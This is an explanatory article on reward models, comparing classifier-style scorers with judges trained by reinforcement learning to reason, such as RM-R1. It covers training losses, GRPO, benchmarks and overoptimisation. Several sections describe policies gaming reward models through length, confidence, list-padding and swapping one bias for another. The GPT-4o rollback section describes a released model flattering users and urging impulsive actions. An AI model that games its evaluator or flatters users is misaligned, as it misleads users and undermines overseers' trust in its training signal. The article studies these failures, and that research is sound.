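# Reward models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with classifier-style reward models

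## Reward models and how they are trained

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's answers. During fine-tuning, the language model, called the policy, answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models became a standard tool with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT.

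Most reward models have been classifiers, networks that read a prompt and an answer and output a single number. Since 2025, many research groups have instead used reinforcement learning to train language models that reason in writing about an answer before judging it. These models are slower and cost more to run, but their developers hope they will give more accurate verdicts and a training signal that is harder for a policy to exploit. Evidence that a model's verdicts are more accurate does not necessarily show that its training signal is harder to exploit.

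### Why fine-tuning needs a judge

For some tasks, a short program can grade a model's output by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or by running tests on a piece of code. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it requires no learned reward model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe two limitations of this approach in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. A checker needs a reference answer or an exact specification, and many domains have neither. It also tends to give a single pass or fail at the end of a long solution, without assessing the steps that led there.

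Lambert (2026) gives a more everyday example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which prints two chatbots' responses to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both poems are competent and on topic. No rule settles which is better, but most readers will prefer one.

The usual way around this is to collect comparisons, in which people or a strong language model pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. This works partly because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The label is only relative, so the chosen answer may also be wrong, just less wrong than the other.

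Comparisons alone cannot train a policy with reinforcement learning, because the policy keeps producing new answers that no annotator has seen. A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons and then scores each answer the policy produces. Because the reward model approximates human judgment imperfectly, the policy may learn to produce answers that earn a high reward without having the qualities the designers wanted the reward to measure, a problem called reward hacking.

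### The classifier

To build a classifier-style reward model, developers start from an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a small linear layer. The new layer converts the network's internal state at the last token of the text into one number, the score, and the model generates no text. Papers also call this kind of model a scalar or discriminative reward model.

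The training data are pairs, but the output is a score for a single answer, so the training loss has to connect the two. The standard connection is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians have long used to rank players from match results. Give each item a score r. The probability that item A beats item B is then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

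where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In reward modelling the items are answers to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss for one labelled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the classifier gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5. The predicted probability of the human choice is then 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the same scores would give that choice a probability of only about 0.18 and a loss of about 1.70. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability, so pairs that the classifier orders wrongly have a larger effect on training (0.82 in the second case) than pairs it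 orders correctly (0.18 in the first).

The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. A score of 2.0 has no fixed meaning on its own.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out the formula's assumptions about annotators. They are that each answer has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between the biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone.

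Sun and colleagues also point out that reward models have few comparisons per answer to learn from. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical reward-model dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate a separate strength for every answer. The classifier still works because it predicts strength from the text, so it can apply what it learns from one pair to other answers, including those no one has compared.

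Developers also use other classification losses. Sun and colleagues show that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, and that ordinary right-or-wrong classifiers can do this too. When annotators rate answers rather than choosing between them, developers may train the model to predict the rating directly.

The standard training method has changed less than the many proposed variants suggest. Lambert reports that developers mostly train for one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and shuffling them into the dataset caused overfitting, so OpenAI kept all pairs from one prompt in the same training step. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the loss that required a wider score gap for strong preferences than for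 weak ones. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing the benefit shrink at larger scale.

Reward models also differ in how much of an answer each score covers. A process reward model scores each step of a solution and needs labels for those steps in training. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution, although some researchers use the term only for models that predict, at every token, whether the solution will end in a correct answer. The dispute over whether to use classifiers or reasoning judges is mostly about scores for whole answers.

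### The generative judge

A language model can also judge answers by writing an assessment. The developer gives it a prompt containing the user's question, the answers and instructions on how to judge them. Lambert reprints a well-known example from MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots. The model's instructions are to compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and similar qualities, explain its view briefly, and end with a verdict in a fixed format, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie. It must also ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, all of which are known to sway such judges. A program then reads the verdict from the last line.

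A language model in this role is called a generative reward model, and the reasons it writes are called its rationale. Some hybrid systems generate a critique and then pass it to a scalar layer, while others prompt the model to judge whether an answer is correct and use the probability of the word "Yes" as the score.

A pointwise judge scores one answer by itself, while a pairwise judge chooses the better of two. A classifier scores answers pointwise even though it is trained on pairs. A generative judge can work either way, but the choice affects how many calls it needs. To score eight answers to one prompt, a pointwise judge needs eight calls. A pairwise judge that compares each answer with every other needs 28, or 56 if it judges each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first position, and the wins and losses must still be converted into scores.

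Published assessments of the two designs differ. Lambert writes that generative reward models, including those trained specifically to judge, tend to score below existing reward models on the standard tests. In direct comparisons, Liu and colleagues find that generative models typically do better on some reasoning tasks when both kinds start from the same base model. Both can be true, because rankings of published models reflect differences in size and training data as well as design, and a strong classifier may rank high because of better data. Using the same base model controls for size but not for training data.

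### Training the judge by reinforcement learning

A judge that works from a prompt alone has not been trained to judge. It can be trained by distillation, in which it learns to imitate the written judgments of a stronger model. Reinforcement learning doesn't need written judgments, only pairs of responses labelled to show which is better. A rule can easily check whether the judge's verdict matches the label, even when no rule can check which response is better, as with two poems, so the preference data make judging a task with verifiable rewards.

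To train the judge, the trainer gives it one labelled pair and samples several judgments. Because sampling is random, the rationales differ, and the verdicts often do too. Each judgment whose verdict matches the label gets a reward of, say, +1, and the others get −1. This reward is outcome-only because it doesn't depend on the quality of the rationale. An algorithm then makes the successful judgments more likely and the failures less likely.

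The algorithm is usually Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a language model for mathematics. Any such method needs a yardstick for what counts as a good reward on a given prompt. The older method of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second large network to predict it. GRPO uses the other samples in the group. Each sample receives an advantage,

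advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and the update raises the probability of samples with a positive advantage and lowers that of samples with a negative one.

Suppose a judge writes four judgments of one pair and three reach the right verdict. The rewards are +1, +1, +1 and −1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.87, about 0.58, and the wrong one gets (−1 − 0.5) / 0.87, about −1.73, so the single failure weighs as much as the three successes together. Rewards of 1 and 0 would produce the same advantages, because the division removes the scale. The exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation, which *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, mentions in passing. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four changes the advantages to 0.5 and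 −1.5.

GRPO applies the advantage to every token of the judgment, in both the rationale and the verdict. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) attribute the difficulty of credit assignment to sparse rewards like this one. The reward comes only once, at the end, and does not indicate which sentence earned it. A muddled argument that happens to reach the right verdict is therefore rewarded as much as a sound one. Such lucky verdicts are common in pairwise judging, where a random guess matches the label half the time.

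GRPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. For each token, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Once that ratio passes a set bound in the desired direction, the token stops contributing to the update.

When all the judgments in a group earn the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k)) / G when k of G samples are correct. This is 0.50 for an even split, 0.43 for three out of four, and zero for a unanimous group. If the model is right with probability p, a group is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

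By that formula, a judge with a 70% chance of being right on a pair wastes about 6% of its groups of eight, and one with a 90% chance wastes 43%. Training therefore slows down as the judge improves, unless the trainer supplies harder pairs. Bay and Yearick applied the same calculation to Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 maths problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system that samples more prompts than it needs and discards those with unanimous groups to avoid this problem.

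### Training a policy with the judge

Reinforcement learning can enter twice, and the two uses are easy to confuse because both may run on GRPO.

| | Training the judge | Training a policy with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model that changes | the judge | the policy |
| Samples in a group | judgments of one labelled pair | answers to one prompt |
| Source of the reward | agreement between verdict and label | the judge's score or preference |
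| Labels | one for each pair | none |

An RL-trained reward model is itself trained by reinforcement learning. A classifier-style reward model is trained by ordinary supervised learning on labelled pairs, and its only role in reinforcement learning is to provide the scores used to train a policy. The reward model normally stays fixed while the policy trains, but *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant that periodically retrains it on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data.

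Since the judge is imperfect, developers usually hold the policy close to its starting point. They measure how far it has moved by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a number for how much one probability distribution P differs from another, Q:

KL(P, Q) = sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. Suppose the original model answers a question with "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the policy has shifted to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the policy from the original is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51, so the KL divergence is not a true distance, though people in the field often call it one. For whole answers, the sum would cover far too many possible texts, so programs estimate it by sampling answers from the policy and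 averaging the policy's log-probability for each answer minus the original model's.

A common training objective is the reward model's score minus a constant times the policy's KL divergence from the original model. This penalty is large when the policy favours text that the original model would rarely write. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, and the *DeepSeekMath* experiment used a coefficient of 0.04 and 64 sampled answers per question. Researchers also use the KL divergence to measure how strongly a policy has been optimised against its reward model, and they plot quality against it.

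Best-of-n selection uses a reward model without training the policy. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. A larger n puts more optimization pressure on the reward model, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer whose score is too high by mistake. The pressure is still milder than in reinforcement learning, which according to Lambert moves the policy much further from the original model in KL divergence. Best-of-n takes little compute, so many papers use it as a first check on whether a reward model is useful in practice.

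### The benchmarks

Most tests of reward models measure accuracy, which is how often the model picks the answer labelled as better. Seven benchmarks recur in research on reasoning judges.

- *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers to prompts on chat, reasoning and safety.
- RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tests several skills on new human-written prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor.
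- RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small errors of content and ignores differences of style.
- RMB tests judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness across dozens of everyday situations, both on pairs and on longer lists of answers.
- PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, tests agreement with human votes and the ability to pick correct answers to problems with known solutions.
- JudgeBench tests judges on difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, where one answer is objectively right and the other wrong.
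- Arena-Hard measures policies, not reward models: a strong language model compares a policy's answers to hard user prompts with those of a baseline model.

Researchers disagree about how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness. Malik and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2 correlate highly with performance in later use. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy may not reflect how well a reward model selects answers or trains a policy, and they recommend testing each model in its intended role. One reason for caution is that a benchmark's answers are fixed, while a policy's answers keep changing during training. Pan and colleagues note that the policy moves further and further from the reward model's training data, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

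## How policies exploit classifier-style reward models

As a policy drifts away from its reward model's training data, its reward keeps rising, but its answers may not keep improving. Checking the answers with human annotators is expensive, because they would have to judge new ones at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a cheaper way in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their OpenAI experiment used GPT-3 models that are small by current standards, but later work still builds on it. For example, a 2026 experiment at Meta and Yale reuses the design to compare reasoning and non-reasoning judges.

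### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues replaced the human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter classifier from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used these scores to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller classifiers, the proxies, on most of the pairs. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time, either by training with PPO or by best-of-n selection. Because the gold model takes few resources to run, they could score the answers with both models throughout and see where their scores diverged.

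The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, flattened and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n the divergence follows from n alone, as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With the original policy's average score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

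best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α determines the early gain and β determines how quickly it erodes. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The derivative of the second formula is α − β ln d − β. It is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the gold score peaks at

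d = exp(α/β − 1),

where its value is β × d. By the same formula, the whole gain has gone at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β).

A small change in β can move the peak a long way. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak under reinforcement learning is at a KL divergence of about 7.4, with a gain of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to a divergence of about 20 and raises the gain to 1.79. Larger proxies helped in the same way, because in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, while α could be kept the same for every proxy size.

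More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change it.

Two results were less expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The more capable policy therefore did not exploit the proxy sooner, though the comparison covered only two sizes. The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, had an effect similar to stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score the policy reached at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

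The same pattern can occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits them when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### Why the true reward falls

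Part of the explanation is selection. A proxy's score for an answer is the true reward plus an error, so picking the highest scores also picks answers with large positive errors. If the true rewards and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error).

When the two variances are equal, the true reward rises by half a point for every point the proxy's score gains. Selection of this kind makes the proxy's score too optimistic, but it never makes the true reward fall.

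Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. Suppose that in the training pairs the longer answer is usually the better one. The classifier learns to give higher scores to longer answers, but its data doesn't show the length at which more words stop helping. The policy, rewarded for length, goes past that point. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that strong optimisation pushes a policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score.

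Wang and colleagues hypothesize more generally that any evaluator reduces a goal with many aspects to a simple score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may then score the same, and the policy would drift towards whichever is easier to produce. They apply this hypothesis to AI judges and automatic checkers as well as to classifiers. If they are right, replacing a classifier with a reasoning judge may change which errors a policy can exploit but will not remove all of them.

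If distribution shift is the cause, retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers should help. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that splitting the same distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model at each, adds βd ln k to the final gold score. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances add up.

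A fixed set of comparisons can support only so much optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling from a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain over the original policy cannot exceed

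σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data carry no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is just the average. The best a policy can do is pick the best of those 2pM, and the maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the data ceiling by about 38%. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), moving the policy further gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

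The theory assumes independent rewards, but real classifiers generalise from one answer to similar ones, so it needed a test. Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score under best-of-n, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact form of the curve. Aouad and colleagues also calculated what reinforcement learning would produce in an idealised case, but they did not train a policy.

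### Length, style and agreement

Policies exploit whatever features a classifier overvalues. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured several such biases in five classifiers. Three were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one of which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The others were a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one built on the DeBERTa network.

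Fein and colleagues tested for length bias using school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer and a correct one, both averaging under 200 words, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477. A classifier without a length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and more often ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the researchers conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

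The classifiers also favored confident answers. When the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, their accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average, and all five models gave wrong answers higher scores without a hedge than with one.

To measure style, the researchers asked whether a text was more typical of one language model than of the others in a panel of ten, and correlated this with its reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every classifier's rewards had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with the styles of particular language models. By their rough measure, that links 4% to 16% of the variation in reward rankings to a writing style.

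The test of sycophancy, or agreement with the user, used only questions on which the classifier gave the right answer the top score when the user offered no opinion. Fein and colleagues then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message, and the classifiers favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The older DeBERTa model had the highest rate, at 63%, and the Allen Institute's model had a rate of 58%.

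Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found one direction in the classifier's internal state that corresponded to length and another that corresponded to hedging, then subtracted both before the scoring layer. This shrank both biases and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one percentage point. The method failed for sycophancy, because any change that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or did other damage.

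Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a small bias in the scores becomes a large bias in the policy. Under a KL penalty with constant c, the ideal trained policy gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(score / c), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that 20% of a policy's answers to some prompt endorse the user's false belief, and that these answers score one point higher than the rest. Training raises their share to 40% with c = 1, 65% with c = 0.5, and 97% with c = 0.2. If the original policy never endorses the belief, the share stays at zero.

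Shapira and colleagues tested how often real classifiers have such a gap. They took questions in which the user signals a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n selection produced more sycophancy as n grew, and on the others it produced less.

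They trace the gap to annotators who prefer answers that agree with the user. This failure differs from the one in Gao's experiment because a classifier that learns such a preference has fitted its data correctly, and more data of the same kind would only improve the fit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot detect a mismatch between labels and what people want, because they treat the gold model's scores as the truth.

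Shapira and colleagues see this as a reason to consider feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, but such feedback can fail too. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gemma, a Google language model, judged answers by the written principles of Anthropic's Claude, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's preferences still rewarded sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o rollback

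On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic policy to the public as an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

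OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

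Before release, the update scored well on OpenAI's own test sets, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released it. The user trial was a weak safeguard because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had gone into the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the trial too.

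The incident fits the account by Shapira and colleagues but is not a clean test of it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, published no experiment that isolated the new signal, and did not say whether a classifier produced that signal.

### Ensembles and shared errors

If each classifier makes its own mistakes, combining several should cancel some of them out. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this at Google in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times as a reward model, again varying only the seed, which gave them 25 reward models per size.

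The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out preference data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they differed widely on new answers. Two models with different pretraining chose different best answers out of 16 more than half the time, and training a policy against one of them made them disagree further.

The Bradley-Terry loss determines only the differences between scores, so each classifier can have its own zero point for every prompt. This makes a median or minimum across classifiers meaningless. To make the scores comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

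They then used best-of-n selection on the Reddit summaries and had a larger reward model compare each selected summary with one from the original policy. Summaries selected by single reward models won 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90% with an ensemble whose members also differed in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they trained a separate policy at each of several strengths of the KL penalty. A weaker penalty let the policy move further from the original and earn more reward, but in some cases the larger model scored it lower than policies trained with a stronger penalty. This was most prominent with single reward models. It happened with the more diverse ensembles only at the smallest size.

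Some exploits persisted because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary without numbers has fewer facts to get wrong.

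Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement among an ensemble's members indicates uncertainty, and that the members tend to disagree on borderline answers. Far from the training data, the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then looks like certainty. Pretraining several models also takes a lot of compute. Later researchers have reduced the compute needed, according to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), by putting several scoring layers on one shared network or by averaging the weights of several reward models into one. Both methods leave the members with much in common. Another approach, adversarial training, trains the classifier on examples of its own mistakes.

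### Correcting one bias at a time

A simpler remedy is to find a bias and subtract it from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this with length in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against a Skywork-Reward-V2 classifier and deducted a penalty for every 100 tokens. The table compares runs without a penalty to runs with the highest penalty, averaged over four seeds.

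| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. The policy's score on a multiple-choice test of knowledge did not change. Training without the penalty did not affect confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty moved the policy from exploiting one flaw in the classifier to exploiting another, since classifiers reward confidence. The penalty may also have raised confidence more directly, because leaving out hedges shortens answers.

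A benchmark of fixed answers could have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same classifier with the same correction can produce identical results on such a benchmark and still lead to a better policy, a worse one, or one that has swapped one bias for another, depending on the starting policy. This holds even if the benchmark has access to the true reward. The proof uses a constructed example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported the measurements on optimised policies needed to tell whether a bias had been removed or replaced by another.

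## RM-R1 and J1: reward models trained to reason before judging

Correcting a classifier's score for one bias leaves its other weaknesses in place. In 2025, several research groups instead trained judges to reason before giving a verdict. A judge that first solves the problem, or first decides what a good answer needs, may depend less on length, confidence and other surface features. RM-R1, from the University of Illinois and three other universities, and J1, from Meta, are two detailed tests of this idea. Both groups measured how often their judges pick the better of two fixed answers, but neither reported whether a policy can learn to exploit the judge.

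### The RM-R1 recipe

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained pairwise judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, starting from Qwen2.5 instruct models, which are open language models from Alibaba that can already follow instructions. They used about 72,000 labelled pairs from public datasets on chat, safety, maths and code. The largest source was a Skywork collection of 80,000 pairs. They discarded about 30% of it because every rejected answer in that part contained a formatting marker that the chosen answer lacked. A judge could have learned to look for the marker instead of comparing the answers.

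The first of two training stages is distillation on about 8,700 of the pairs. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge each pair in writing. Claude got about a quarter of the verdicts wrong, mostly on harder chat questions. The researchers gave these faulty judgments, along with the correct verdicts, to OpenAI's o3, which wrote corrected versions. They then trained the Qwen model to imitate Claude's correct judgments and o3's corrected ones. Because o3 knew the verdicts in advance, imitating its judgments may teach a model more about justifying a verdict than about reaching one.

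The second stage is GRPO on the other 64,000 or so pairs. The judge writes seven judgments of each pair, and each judgment gets a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 otherwise. A small KL penalty keeps the judge close to the distilled model. Chen and colleagues also tried a reward for correct formatting, but it made no significant difference because the distilled model already followed the format.

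Following its prompt, the judge first classifies the user's question as "chat" or "reasoning". For a reasoning question, such as a maths or coding problem, the judge solves the problem itself and then compares both answers with its own solution. For a chat question, it writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria with a justification of the weights. It then assesses both answers against the rubric, quoting or summarising them as evidence, and ends with a verdict.

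A second set of RM-R1 judges started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 examples distilled from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Because these models could already reason at length, they skipped the first stage and went straight to reinforcement learning.

### The sickle-cell example

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of distillation with an example in which a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One answer lists 11 symptoms without explaining them, including "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and vision loss. The other explains the disease, describes seven symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor.

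In a comparison of two answers about a disease's symptoms, a 14-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning alone wrote a rubric that weighted relevance at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30% and clarity at 30%. It chose the first answer because the list was relevant, long and tidy, but did not check whether the symptoms were correct. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight, 40%. It identified skin lesions and vision loss as atypical of the disease and correctly chose the second answer.

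RM-R1's rubric was better, but its objection about vision loss is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can block blood vessels in the retina and vision loss is a recognised complication. A reward based only on the final verdict cannot penalise such an error, and judges trained this way often give flawed rationales for correct verdicts.

### What reinforcement learning adds

With only a prompt, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 85.8 on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning without distillation or rubrics raises the score to 89.5. Also asking for rubrics raises it to 90.1, sorting questions into chat and reasoning raises it to 90.8, and distilling first raises it to 91.4. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but by these figures it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Distillation adds the last 0.6, mainly by improving judgments of ordinary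 chat, while accuracy on reasoning questions falls from 96.3 to 95.2.

A second experiment compares RM-R1 with versions of the same model that learned to output a verdict with no reasoning.

| Training of the 32B Qwen model | Writes reasoning | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on verdicts, all pairs | no | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Distillation, then fine-tuning on verdicts | no | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
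| Distillation only, about 8,700 pairs | yes | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | yes | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

Compared with fine-tuning on verdicts from the same data, the full recipe gains 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so chance could produce a half-point difference. Most of the RMB gain is already present after distillation. Reinforcement learning then adds 2.4 points on RewardBench, 2.8 on RM-Bench and 1.0 on RMB.

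The reinforcement learning stage also uses far more pairs than distillation, but the second row of the table suggests that this doesn't explain its contribution. Fine-tuning the distilled model on verdicts without reasoning improved it only slightly on RM-Bench and erased its advantage on RMB, so more labels helped most when the judge kept writing its reasoning.

Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to follow distillation with reinforcement learning. Suppose a judge relies on a shortcut that gives the wrong verdict on a share ε of the distillation examples and on a larger share δ of all pairs. Abandoning the shortcut reduces the judge's error on the distillation data by only ε but raises the expected reward in reinforcement learning by δ. A small dataset may contain no counterexamples to the shortcut. If ε is 0.0001, the chance that 8,700 independent examples include none is 0.9999^8700,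 or about 42%.

The argument only loosely fits the experiment. It depends on the distillation data leaving out cases where the teacher did badly, but the researchers had o3 correct those cases and kept them. It also doesn't explain why reinforcement learning would beat fine-tuning on the verdicts for all the pairs, because the shortcut fails equally often in both.

### Size, length and stability

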